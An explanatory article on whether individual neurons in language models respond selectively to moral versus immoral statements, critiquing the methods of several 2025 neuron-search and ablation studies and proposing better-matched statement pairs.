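# Do individual neurons in language models respond selectively to moral and immoral statements?

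## What is being asked, and what a neuron in a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which contains many simple computing units called neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has about 459,000 neurons, in 32 layers of 14,336 each. As the model processes text, each neuron outputs numbers that researchers can record.

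Some researchers have searched such recordings for neurons that respond to morality. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from COAI, reports small sets of neurons that activate more for morally approved statements than for immoral ones, and a few that do the reverse. If some neurons do respond to morality, an auditor could monitor them to see when a model treats a situation as a moral one, and an engineer could perhaps adjust them. But "this neuron responds to morality" can mean several different things, some much easier to show than others. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a neuron computes.

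### One sentence through a transformer

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "She returned the lost wallet." becomes roughly "She", "returned", "the", "lost", "wallet" and the full stop. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral content in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose token vectors each have 2,048 coordinates.

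This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for "multilayer perceptron"), and both work by addition:

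stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens. At "wallet" it can bring in information from "returned" and "lost", so that the stream there carries something like "lost property that someone gave back". A token's stream can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Every neuron therefore has exactly the same activation at "She" in "She returned the lost wallet" and "She kept the lost wallet", and any moral difference has to appear at the verb or after it. To reduce a sentence to one vector, Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens, while Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, take only the last one.

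The feed-forward layer works on each token separately, and the neurons are its hidden units. In the simplest version a neuron computes

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here a is the neuron's activation for a token, x is the token's residual-stream vector (after rescaling), w is the neuron's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The product w · x multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how well x matches the pattern in w. One common choice of σ, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero, so the activation is zero unless the match is good enough.

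Most newer models use a gated version. Changing the letters slightly, the formula that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give for it is

a = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

with two lists of weights, g (the gate) and u. Suppose that at "wallet" g · x is 2 and u · x is 1.5. In Llama models σ(z) is z / (1 + e^−z), which turns 2 into 1.76, so the activation is 2.64. If g · x were −3, the gate would let through only −0.14 and the activation would be −0.21, which is nearly off. But u · x can also be negative. With an open gate and u · x at −1.5, the same neuron outputs −2.64.

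Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because strong activations of each sign occur on different input patterns and push the residual stream in opposite directions. So "activates more for moral statements" is ambiguous in a gated model. A neuron that averages −0.2 on moral text and −2.0 on immoral text has the higher activation on moral text, but it arguably responds to the immoral text.

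Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The layer multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation, sums the results, and adds the total to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token. A neuron can influence what the model writes only through what it adds to the stream.

One reason to study neurons rather than the coordinates of the residual stream is that σ acts on each neuron individually. No single coordinate of the stream has a comparable special standing, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this makes a large practical difference. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets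 of units that account for how it matches verbs to subjects. The sets built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Some authors call those output coordinates "neurons" too, so it is worth checking which kind of unit a study measured.

### Why one neuron often responds to many things

A neuron in a language model often responds to several different kinds of text, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

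The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A model has far more things worth tracking than it has neurons, but only a few of them are present in any given text, so it can represent each one as a combination of several neurons and reuse those neurons in other combinations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses a pigeonhole argument: if a layer of n neurons reacts to many more than n things, the average neuron must react to more than one. The same paper gives the example of the phrase "social security". Several neurons activate on it, and each also activates on plenty of unrelated text, but the unrelated text differs from neuron to neuron, so their summed activations mark the phrase well even though no single neuron does.

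Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that polysemantic neurons can lower a model's loss even without it. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron switches on for one situation only, the model gets that one right and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it switches on for two, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

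A dataset of moral statements shows only part of what a neuron does. A neuron could separate kind acts from cruel ones across hundreds of sentences and also respond to Korean text, but the dataset would not reveal its response to Korean.

Researchers are less sure than they were a few years ago how serious this problem is in practice. *Toy Models of Superposition* already noted that clean and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are. Neurons scored about as well as units trained to be interpretable when the test used only their highest activations, but noticeably worse over a wider range. This is a problem for moral-neuron studies that compare average activations over whole statements, because most of those activations are probably not among the highest. Still, a single neuron can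 have a large effect on a model's output. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By rescaling one neuron in layer 23, they switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

### Directions and features

A concept such as morality can be easy to read from a layer even if no single neuron tracks it, because a direction may track it instead. A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates of a layer's activation vector h, and a text's score on it is v · h, where v is the list of weights. Yu and colleagues build a direction for care, for example, by averaging the residual stream over statements about care and subtracting its average over a set of contrast statements. Reblitz-Richardson instead trains a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell moral from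 neutral sentences, and uses the probe's weights as the direction. Within a feed-forward layer, a single neuron is the special case with a weight of one on one coordinate and zero on the rest, so any neuron that tracks morality is also a direction that tracks it.

A feature, as the word is used here, is a unit that a sparse autoencoder learns. This is a second, small network that researchers train on a layer's activations after the model itself is finished. It re-describes each activation vector as a sum,

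x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and each f says how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so for any given token nearly all the f's are zero. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way and found them easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

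Newer work seems to support that caution. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a feed-forward layer's computation instead of re-describing its activations. Many of the learned features were near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up more than half of all feature activity. When the researchers trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were also copies of neurons. They also found exceptions. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combines neurons to recover a clean "red" feature. We can't know in advance whether morality will be more like "red" or more like a concept with its own neuron.

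### What counts as moral

Researchers looking for a moral neuron need statements that differ morally, and most choose them using Moral Foundations Theory. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed it to explain why moral codes vary so much between cultures yet share recurring themes. According to the theory, moral judgement builds on a few innate kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some later versions add liberty. The theory describes what people moralise about but does not establish whether they are right to.

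Moral foundations theory appeals to interpretability researchers partly for practical reasons. It supplies a short list of domains, each with a good and a bad pole (such as care and harm, or loyalty and betrayal), and a researcher can write statements for each. Yu and colleagues add that the foundations show up systematically in ordinary language, which is what a language model learns from. Reblitz-Richardson openly calls the choice of theory pragmatic.

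One rival theory, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, holds that diverse moral judgements are largely based on perceived harm. If that is closer to the truth, neurons that seem to respond separately to care, loyalty and sanctity may all be responding to harm in different settings. The list of foundations has also changed, and a 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. It is therefore safer to use the foundations to sort statements than to assume they must exist inside a model.

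In all this work, "moral" means what a dataset's creators or raters call moral. The best-known example is the ETHICS dataset, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its commonsense-morality labels come from annotators in the United States. When ten annotators in India relabelled each short test example, their majority vote matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the paper attributes many of the mismatches to idioms and misunderstandings. That is good agreement, but *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, cautions that such labels do not necessarily show that an action is morally correct. A neuron that matched the labels perfectly would track the judgments of a particular group of people. This hardly matters for theft or rescue, but it matters more for authority and sanctity, because people differ widely in how much weight they give those foundations.

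### Five things the claim could mean

With these terms in place, "this neuron responds to morality" separates into five claims:

1. The neuron's activation differs, on average, between the moral and the immoral statements that the researchers used.
2. The difference holds on new statements that played no part in picking out the neuron.
3. Valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the things described are), vocabulary and topic do not explain the difference. Only a neuron that meets this condition is selective for morality.
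4. The neuron meets the three conditions above, and changing its activation also changes the model's moral output, such as its verdict on an act.
5. The neuron has this effect as part of a mechanism specialised for morality.

Each claim adds a condition to the ones before it, so each is harder to establish. The first is easy to establish, because among 459,000 neurons some will respond differently to any two sets of sentences. Testing on new statements guards against such chance differences, but not against a flaw that the new statements share with the old ones. The most likely flaw is hard to remove because, as *Value Entanglement* (2026) notes, moral scenarios are inherently pleasant or unpleasant. Reblitz-Richardson found a component common to all six foundations but leaves open whether it reflects morality or just emotional charge.

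Recordings alone cannot establish the fourth claim. Neither can an effect on the output alone, since a neuron that is not selective for morality may also have one. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, distinguish a neuron's label from its causal role in the model's moral output. They warn that a high-ranking "ethics" neuron may have little causal effect, and that ethics can play a large role in a model where few neurons have an ethics label. The fifth claim needs further evidence, because a selective neuron might change verdicts simply by pushing the model toward "no". Artificially activating such a neuron would also change the model's answers to arithmetic questions.

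A hypothetical neuron shows how much the first and third claims differ. Suppose researchers test it on many pairs like the first two rows of this table.

| Statement | Raters' verdict | What it describes | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comforted the crying child. | moral | pleasant | 1.9 |
| She mocked the crying child. | immoral | unpleasant | 0.3 |
| She testified about her brother's brutal attack. | moral | unpleasant | 0.3 |
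| She enjoyed a lovely holiday on her friend's stolen savings. | immoral | pleasant | 1.8 |

The neuron responds to pleasantness. Over all four statements, the pleasant ones average 1.85 and the unpleasant ones 0.3, while the moral ones average 1.1 and the immoral ones 1.05. The original pairs do not reveal this, because the moral statement gets 1.9 and the immoral one 0.3, and the neuron would also pass on new pairs written the same way. Setting it to zero might still make the model's moral advice sound colder, so researchers who had not tested the statements in the last two rows could easily report that they had found a moral neuron and shown that it matters.

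## How researchers have searched for such neurons

Searches for moral neurons tend to follow the same procedure. Researchers collect texts that differ in some moral property, run them through a model, record every neuron's activations and keep the neurons that pass a selection rule as candidates. They then change the candidates' activations while the model answers questions and check whether its answers change.

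Four studies from 2025 went through all of these steps. They differ most in what they compared: moral statements with immoral ones, stories about one value with stories about others, a value with its opposite, or aggressive text with friendly text. A neuron that responds selectively in one comparison does not necessarily do so in the others, so the four results should not be treated as evidence about a single kind of neuron.

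### Moral statements against immoral ones

Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) made the most direct comparison of moral and immoral statements in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, the conference paper of the COAI study. They assembled 240 pairs of statements covering six moral foundations, including liberty, or 40 pairs per foundation if divided evenly. They also added a smaller set of morally neutral statements as controls. Their web account, *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, gives examples. In one care pair, the moral statement is "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress", and the immoral one says it is acceptable to ignore a stranger's suffering. In another pair, one statement calls feeding and sheltering homeless people a fundamental duty, and the other denies that society has any such obligation.

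These statements are opinions about what people should do, not descriptions of acts. The two statements in each pair share a topic, but in both examples the moral one asserts a duty and the immoral one denies it. A neuron that responds to the language of obligation could therefore activate more for the moral statement in both pairs, even if it doesn't respond to anything about helping people.

The researchers ran the statements through several well-known models, including base models and versions trained to follow instructions. They recorded the activations with TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, and applied two filters. The first was consistency, the share of pairs in which a neuron's activation is higher for the moral statement, and its threshold was typically 55 to 60%. The second was the size of the difference, which typically had to be at least 0.005. With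 40 care pairs and a 60% threshold, a neuron passes the consistency filter as a "moral neuron" if the moral statement has the higher activation in at least 24 pairs, and as an "immoral neuron" if the immoral statement does.

This rule is lenient, because a neuron can respond in the wrong direction on 16 of the 40 pairs and still pass, and many would pass by chance. The number of neurons that the 0.005 minimum excludes depends on the model and the layer, because typical activation sizes vary widely. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* also doesn't explain how it turned one activation per token into one number per statement. Neither filter uses the neutral statements, so a "moral neuron" could be one that is less active on immoral statements, with no special response to moral ones.

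Most of the neurons that passed responded to moral statements from one domain. The results were clearest for care, sanctity and liberty. The care neurons responded to language about empathy, help and protection, the sanctity neurons to words suggesting sacredness, purity or contamination, and the liberty neurons to themes of autonomy and resistance to oppression. The signals for loyalty and fairness were more diffuse. In the conference paper, Schacht and Lanquillon likewise report the largest sets of neurons for care and sanctity, and smaller ones for fairness and loyalty.

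Vocabulary may partly explain this pattern. A word like "sacred" is almost enough to mark a sentence as being about sanctity, whereas fairness usually depends on who got what, and why. The neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the researchers give some support to this explanation, because the most accurate ones often described narrow patterns, such as harm to vulnerable groups, rather than harm in general.

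To test whether the candidate neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers collected two responses to each prompt, one from the normal model and one with those neurons set to zero. They scored both with a probe they had trained to distinguish moral from neutral content, and treated a large drop in the score as evidence that the neurons affect the response. In some models, setting the care neurons to zero made answers to ethically charged prompts less empathetic and more neutral or apathetic. Raising the activations of some of these neurons occasionally made answers more caring when the model had wavered. The results varied between domains.

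A less empathetic answer can express the same moral judgement. If someone asks whether it is all right to walk past an injured stranger, the normal model might answer that it isn't, and that the stranger must be frightened and in pain, while the ablated model might answer only that someone should call an ambulance. The advice is much the same, but the second answer contains less moral language, so a probe trained on moral and neutral text would probably give it a lower score.

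Some of the sanctity neurons also responded to punctuation or sentence structure, and strongly suppressing them sometimes made the text less coherent. This fits badly with Schacht and Lanquillon's conclusion that their results support "discrete sub-circuits" for moral outputs. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, they more cautiously describe moral circuits as integrated with the model's general language abilities.

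The web account doesn't give model names, neuron counts or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large any of these effects were. It also doesn't mention a comparison with ablating randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the change comes from ablating neurons in general rather than these specific ones.

### Stories about different values

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, used dilemmas in which someone has to choose between two actions, because people often fail to act on the values they state. They applied their method, ValueExploration, to twelve Chinese social values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Some of these, such as justice and integrity, are plainly moral, but prosperity is not.

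The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the dilemmas, in English and Chinese. Each has a short first-person story, a choice that upholds the value and a tempting choice that violates it. For dedication, one group of stories sets personal interests against social responsibilities. To find neurons, Hu and colleagues used 6,000 dilemmas per value, each with a rationale for the choice that upholds the value. They used 200 more, without rationales, to test the models' behaviour. They studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Mistral were trained mostly on English data, while Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 are stronger in Chinese.

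Their selection rule uses how often a neuron is active and ignores how strongly. A neuron counts as active on a token if its activation is above zero. For each of the twelve values, the researchers calculated the share of tokens on which the neuron was active. They then divided each share by the sum of all twelve, which gives proportions q₁ to q₁₂ that add up to one, and computed the entropy

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q₁₂ log q₁₂)

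Entropy here measures how evenly the neuron spreads its activity over the values. With natural logarithms, it ranges from zero, for a neuron active only in stories about one value, such as justice, to 2.48, for a neuron equally active in all twelve kinds of story. A neuron active on 10% of the tokens in justice stories and 1% of the tokens in the other stories has an entropy of 1.95.

Hu and colleagues kept the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English and the lowest 2% for Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, which has as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, 1.5% is about 6,900. This rule selects that many neurons even if none of them has much of a preference. The formula in the paper also describes an ungated neuron, but all four models are gated. For a gated neuron, the formula registers only whether the gate is open and ignores the second factor, which can make the output negative.

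A bigger problem is that this comparison doesn't contrast moral text with immoral text. Every story contains both a good choice and a bad one, and the rule selects neurons that distinguish, for example, stories about the rule of law from stories about friendliness, so a neuron that responds to courts and contracts would score well.

Hu and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They set the neurons for one value to zero, gave the model the test dilemmas and asked it to state its support for each option as a percentage. They repeated this for each of the twelve values, each time recording the change in support for all twelve. Comparing these changes helps distinguish a selective effect from general damage to the model, which should lower support for all the values to a similar degree. Zeroing justice neurons, for example, should mainly lower support for justice. In all four models,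 the matching value was mostly among the four values that lost the most support. This criterion is lenient, because the matching value would be among those four a third of the time by chance. The researchers do not report a test that zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

The neurons for justice and for the rule of law overlapped heavily, and zeroing either set strongly affected support for the other value. We would expect these results if the two ideas are related, but also if the stories about them share legal vocabulary.

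In a test on Mistral, the researchers replaced their own texts on equality and the rule of law with examples from existing datasets about social bias and safety. The neurons found with these examples had smaller effects on support for those two values. The researchers take this as a sign that their own dataset is better. The original neurons may also have had larger effects partly because the stories used to find them resembled the stories used to test them. Both sets came from the same generator and used the same two conflict topics for each value.

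Neurons found with Chinese text had larger effects than neurons found with English text. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese text gives a stronger signal for Chinese values, but they also switched off a third more neurons for Chinese because they used a cutoff of 2% instead of 1.5%. They describe their work on causal effects as only a beginning.

### A value against its opposite

Comparing a value with its opposite comes closer to comparing right with wrong. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, did this with a method they call ValueLocate. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey of human values, which has four broad dimensions:

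- openness to change, which includes freedom and creativity
- self-transcendence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and social justice
- conservation, which includes obedience, devoutness and cleanliness
- self-enhancement, which includes success, wealth and power

Of Schwartz's values, only self-transcendence comes close to morality in the everyday sense, although conservation overlaps with the authority and sanctity foundations. Caring little about wealth and power doesn't make someone immoral, so the opposite of a Schwartz value is often just a different outlook on life.

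Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 640 descriptions of people who hold one of these values or its opposite, along with 15,000 questions about everyday situations. They gave a model a description and a question, and told it to answer with the described outlook. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, and also used three other models ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

For each prompt, they added up a neuron's activations over all the tokens and counted the neuron as active if the sum was above zero. They then calculated

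δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts describing the value in which the neuron is active, and p⁻ is the same share for prompts describing the opposite. They selected neurons with a δ above 3% as positive neurons and those below −3% as negative ones. A neuron that is active in 54% of the prompts for honesty and helpfulness and in 50% of the prompts for their opposites would pass. That is a slight preference, but the dataset has an average of 3,750 questions per dimension, so a gap of this size is much less likely to be noise than it would be with 40 pairs of statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of a layer's 14,336 neurons passed, or at most about 57, and most of them were around the 15th of its 32 layers.

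The prompt includes the description, so the sum includes the neuron's activations on the description's words. Some candidate neurons may therefore respond to the way GPT-4o describes a generous person and contribute little to the model's generous answers.

Su and colleagues argue that simply switching such neurons off makes little sense, because a value has two poles. To push a model toward a value, they multiplied the activation of each positive neuron by 1 + δγ, with γ usually set to 2, and set the negative neurons' activations to zero wherever they were above zero. To push the model the other way, they swapped the two treatments. A positive neuron with a δ of 5% is boosted by only 10%, so the suppression probably accounts for most of the change. A language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed the value from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged ten runs.

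The table gives their scores for Llama 3.1 8B. It includes CGVST, an existing method for finding neurons that matter for particular tasks, which was not designed to find value neurons.

| Dimension | ValueLocate, toward the value | ValueLocate, toward the opposite | CGVST, toward the value | CGVST, toward the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 2.55 |
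| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 3.85 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 3.88 | 1.30 |

These effects are large, and general damage to the model could hardly explain them, because the scores move in both directions. The effects also appeared on two existing sets of value questions that the researchers had not used to choose the neurons. The edited model scored 4.48 and 4.54 for self-transcendence on these sets, close to the 4.60 in the table.

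Su and colleagues also compared editing the selected neurons with editing the same number of randomly chosen ones, a control missing from the COAI web account and from ValueExploration. They edited between 10 and 50 neurons per dimension. The scores rose steadily as they edited more of the selected neurons, but editing random neurons made no substantial difference. This is good evidence that the selected neurons influence which values the model expresses.

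This is weaker evidence that they are *the* value neurons. The CGVST neurons moved the scores roughly 75% to 90% as far, even though that method is meant to find something else. Either the two methods pick many of the same neurons, or quite different sets of neurons can shift the values in a model's answers. In the second case, the shift would be little evidence of what a given set of neurons responds to.

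Lowering the threshold for δ selected more neurons and moved the scores further, but made the writing worse. The researchers chose a threshold of 3% because text quality levelled off there while the value scores stayed fairly high. They did not evaluate factual accuracy or logical reasoning, so it is unclear whether the edits affected either.

### Aggressive text against friendly text

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, looked for "aggression neurons" in four instruction-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They counted how often each neuron was active on a million aggressive and a million non-aggressive texts, all machine-written. They then selected the neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one of the two collections, again using entropy, but with two categories instead of twelve.

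Lee and colleagues generated the non-aggressive texts from conversations about positive emotions such as gratitude, hope and pride, and then kept those with the lowest toxicity scores. The two collections therefore differ in sentiment and subject matter as well as in aggression. Entropy measures how unevenly a neuron responds to the two collections, not which one activates it more, so it cannot by itself distinguish a neuron that responds to gratitude from one that responds to threats.

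Changing the activations of a small percentage of neurons made all four models more aggressive in at least some conditions. The aggression rate rose from 3% to 36% in one model and from 1% to 5% in another. The test had 75 questions, so the smaller rise is probably about three answers. The 36% and 5% rates are the highest the researchers found for those models among dozens of variants of the experiment. The effect depended on where in the model the neurons were, and it did not grow steadily as more neurons were changed. Some variants left aggression unchanged or slightly reduced it.

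In the model with the largest increase, changing the selected neurons in opposite ways made the answers much more aggressive in both cases. If the neurons simply encoded aggression, opposite changes should have had opposite effects, as they did for Su and colleagues. It seems at least as likely that the changes disrupted whatever normally keeps the model from answering hostile questions with hostility. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would help settle this, but the main results do not include one.

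### Which claims the evidence addresses

"This neuron responds to morality" can stand for five different claims. The selection rules support at most claim 1, that the neuron's activation differs between the moral and immoral statements used. Claim 2 requires the candidate neurons to keep their preferences on new material. Hu and colleagues and Su and colleagues did use new material, but only to test the models' answers. Claim 3 requires separating morality from valence, vocabulary and topic, which none of the rules does. The interventions therefore test only part of claim 4, which concerns the model's moral output. They show that some set of neurons affects the output, but not that those neurons are selective for morality.

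| Study | What it compared | How it chose neurons | Which claims its evidence addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schacht and Lanquillon | Moral and immoral statements in six domains | Higher activation for the same side in at least 55–60% of pairs, by at least 0.005 | Claim 1, and the effect on output in claim 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Stories about twelve Chinese social values | Activity most concentrated on particular values (the lowest 1.5–2% by entropy) | Only the effect on output in claim 4, since it never compares moral with immoral text |
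| Su and colleagues | Prompts describing a Schwartz value and its opposite | Active in at least 3 percentage points more prompts for one side | A version of claim 1 for values in general, and the effect on output in claim 4, with a random-neuron control |
| Lee and colleagues | Aggressive and friendly text | Activity most lopsided between the two collections | A version of claim 1 for aggression, and the effect on output in claim 4 |

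## Choosing moral, immoral and neutral statements

A search for moral neurons can only find neurons that respond differently to the statements a researcher chose. This table shows the activations of three hypothetical neurons on four sentences that differ only in the verb. Slurping soup is bad manners in many places, but it wrongs nobody.

| Statement | Type | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
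| He shared the soup. | moral | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| He stole the soup. | immoral | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| He heated the soup. | neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| He slurped the soup. | breach of convention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

### Three contrasts

Comparing moral with immoral statements tests for moral polarity, which is whether a neuron distinguishes right from wrong. Neuron B's response is 1.8 higher for the moral statement, and neuron C's is 1.8 higher for the immoral one. Neuron A responds equally to the statements about kindness and theft, so its difference is zero and the search discards it, even though it is the only one of the three that responds to moral content in general. The COAI study's filters used this contrast, so they would have missed any neuron like A.

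Comparing moral with neutral statements tests for moral relevance, but the result depends on which statements the researcher counts as "moral". If they describe only wrongdoing, neurons A and C both score 1.8 and neuron B scores 0. If they describe good and bad acts in equal numbers, A scores 1.8 while B and C both score 0.9, even though B responds only to good acts and C only to bad ones. It is better to compare good acts and bad acts with neutral ones separately. Neuron A then scores 1.8 in both comparisons, B scores 1.8 for good acts and 0 for bad acts, and C scores 0 for good acts and 1.8 for bad acts.

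Neuron C responds as strongly to slurping as to a moral violation, so it may respond to any behaviour that people disapprove of. Without a comparison between moral violations and breaches of convention, it would still look like a detector of wrongdoing. Psychologists often distinguish the two by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed it. A host can make slurping acceptable by saying that everyone does it here, but can't make it acceptable to steal from the other guests.

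This contrast can also pick out neurons that respond to how serious an offence is, because stealing is usually worse than slurping. Researchers can reduce this problem by including petty wrongs, such as taking someone's biscuit, and glaring breaches of convention, such as wearing a swimsuit to a business meeting. A harder problem is that Moral Foundations Theory counts disrespect and impurity as moral matters, so many breaches of convention are also moral violations under authority and sanctity. The contrast therefore works best for care and fairness.

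None of the four searches described above made this comparison. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral foundations with six non-moral properties: sentiment, register (how formal the wording is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Grammaticality is the closest of these to convention, because an ungrammatical sentence breaks a rule. But the fault is in the sentence's wording, whereas "He slurped the soup" is a well-formed sentence about someone behaving improperly.

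### Describing, endorsing and judging a wrong

"Immoral statement" can mean several things. A statement can describe a wrong without comment, as in "She betrayed the woman", an example from *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). It can endorse a wrong, as in a COAI statement that ignoring a stranger's suffering is acceptable. Or it can judge a wrong, as in "Betraying a friend is wrong", which mentions a bad act but expresses a view that most people share.

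Each use leads to a different kind of pair:

| Pair | Act | Verdict | Whether most people would accept the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She helped her friend. / She betrayed her friend. | differs | none | no view expressed |
| It's fine to help a friend. / It's fine to betray a friend. | differs | same | differs |
| It's wrong to betray a friend. / It's fine to betray a friend. | same | differs | differs |

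These pairs could select different neurons. A neuron that responds to betrayal would pass with the first two pairs but fail with the third, where both statements mention betrayal. A neuron that responds to objectionable opinions would pass with the last two but not the first, which contains no such opinion. A neuron that responds to condemnation would pass only with the third, where it would be more active on the moral statement, "It's wrong to betray a friend". Researchers using pairs like the third could report it as a neuron for moral goodness, although it would respond just as strongly to "It's wrong to help a friend".

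Researchers can also ask the model to judge an act and record activations just before it answers. The neurons they find this way may promote the answer "yes" or "no" rather than respond to whether the act is moral. Asking both "Was this wrong?" and "Was this all right?" helps separate the two, because the same verdict then requires opposite answers.

Some evidence suggests that the form of a statement affects activations even when the moral content is similar. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on short declarative sentences and applied them to narrative dilemmas. The probes' directions still scored the moral text in each pair above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time on average. But the cutoffs learned from the short sentences transferred badly, and for authority and loyalty the results were close to chance. It is therefore risky to compare a neuron's activation on a description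 with its activation on an endorsement, and safer to compare statements of the same form.

### One published pair, word by word

In the first care pair in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, the moral statement is "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress" and the immoral one is "It's acceptable to ignore a stranger's suffering if it doesn't affect you." Their linguistic structures are not very similar, although COAI describes the two statements in each of its pairs as similar in this respect.

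| Property | Moral statement | Immoral statement |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 12 |
| Tokens, including the full stop | about 13 | about 16 |
| Moral term | "should" (a modal verb expressing duty) | "acceptable" (an adjective expressing permission) |
| Negation | none | "doesn't" |
| Scope | "always" | limited by "if" |
| Topic | rescue | indifference and self-interest |
| Person | "one" | "you" |
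| Tone | formal, high-minded | conversational, with two contractions |

The two statements have the same number of words, but tokenizers usually split "It's", "stranger's" and "doesn't" in two. The three extra tokens matter if a researcher adds up activations over a whole prompt, as Su and colleagues did, because the longer statement can get a higher total just from its length. The only content word the statements share is "stranger".

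Each row except the first gives a possible reason for a neuron to respond more strongly to one of these statements. Over 40 pairs, differences that vary at random would tend to cancel out, but recurring ones would not, and the other published care pair repeats some of these. Its immoral statement again contains a negation ("no obligation"), unlike the moral one, and sounds dismissive ("their own problem"). Two pairs are too few to show how common these differences are in the dataset, but anyone can count the negations and modal verbs in the moral and immoral statements before running a model.

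A tighter version of the pair would be:

- One should always help a stranger in distress.
- One should always ignore a stranger in distress.

These two statements have the same length, grammar, modal verb and scope, and neither contains a negation. Their first three words are also identical, so a neuron's activations can't differ before the main verb. In the original pair, they can differ from the first word.

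Several differences remain. The original immoral statement merely permits indifference, while the new one recommends it. Few people would write that, so a neuron that responds to surprising text could prefer it. "Help" is also a more common and more pleasant word than "ignore". A researcher can deal with the verbs themselves by adding pairs in which they change sides:

- One should always ignore a thief in need of an alibi.
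- One should always help a thief in need of an alibi.

Here "help" appears in the immoral statement. If half the pairs have this form, a neuron that responds only to the word "help" will respond more strongly to the moral statement in just half of them, which is below even COAI's lenient 55% threshold. Even with the verbs reversed, moral statements may still be more pleasant overall than immoral ones. Ruling this out requires statements that vary morality and valence separately.

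### Building the 240 OLMo pairs

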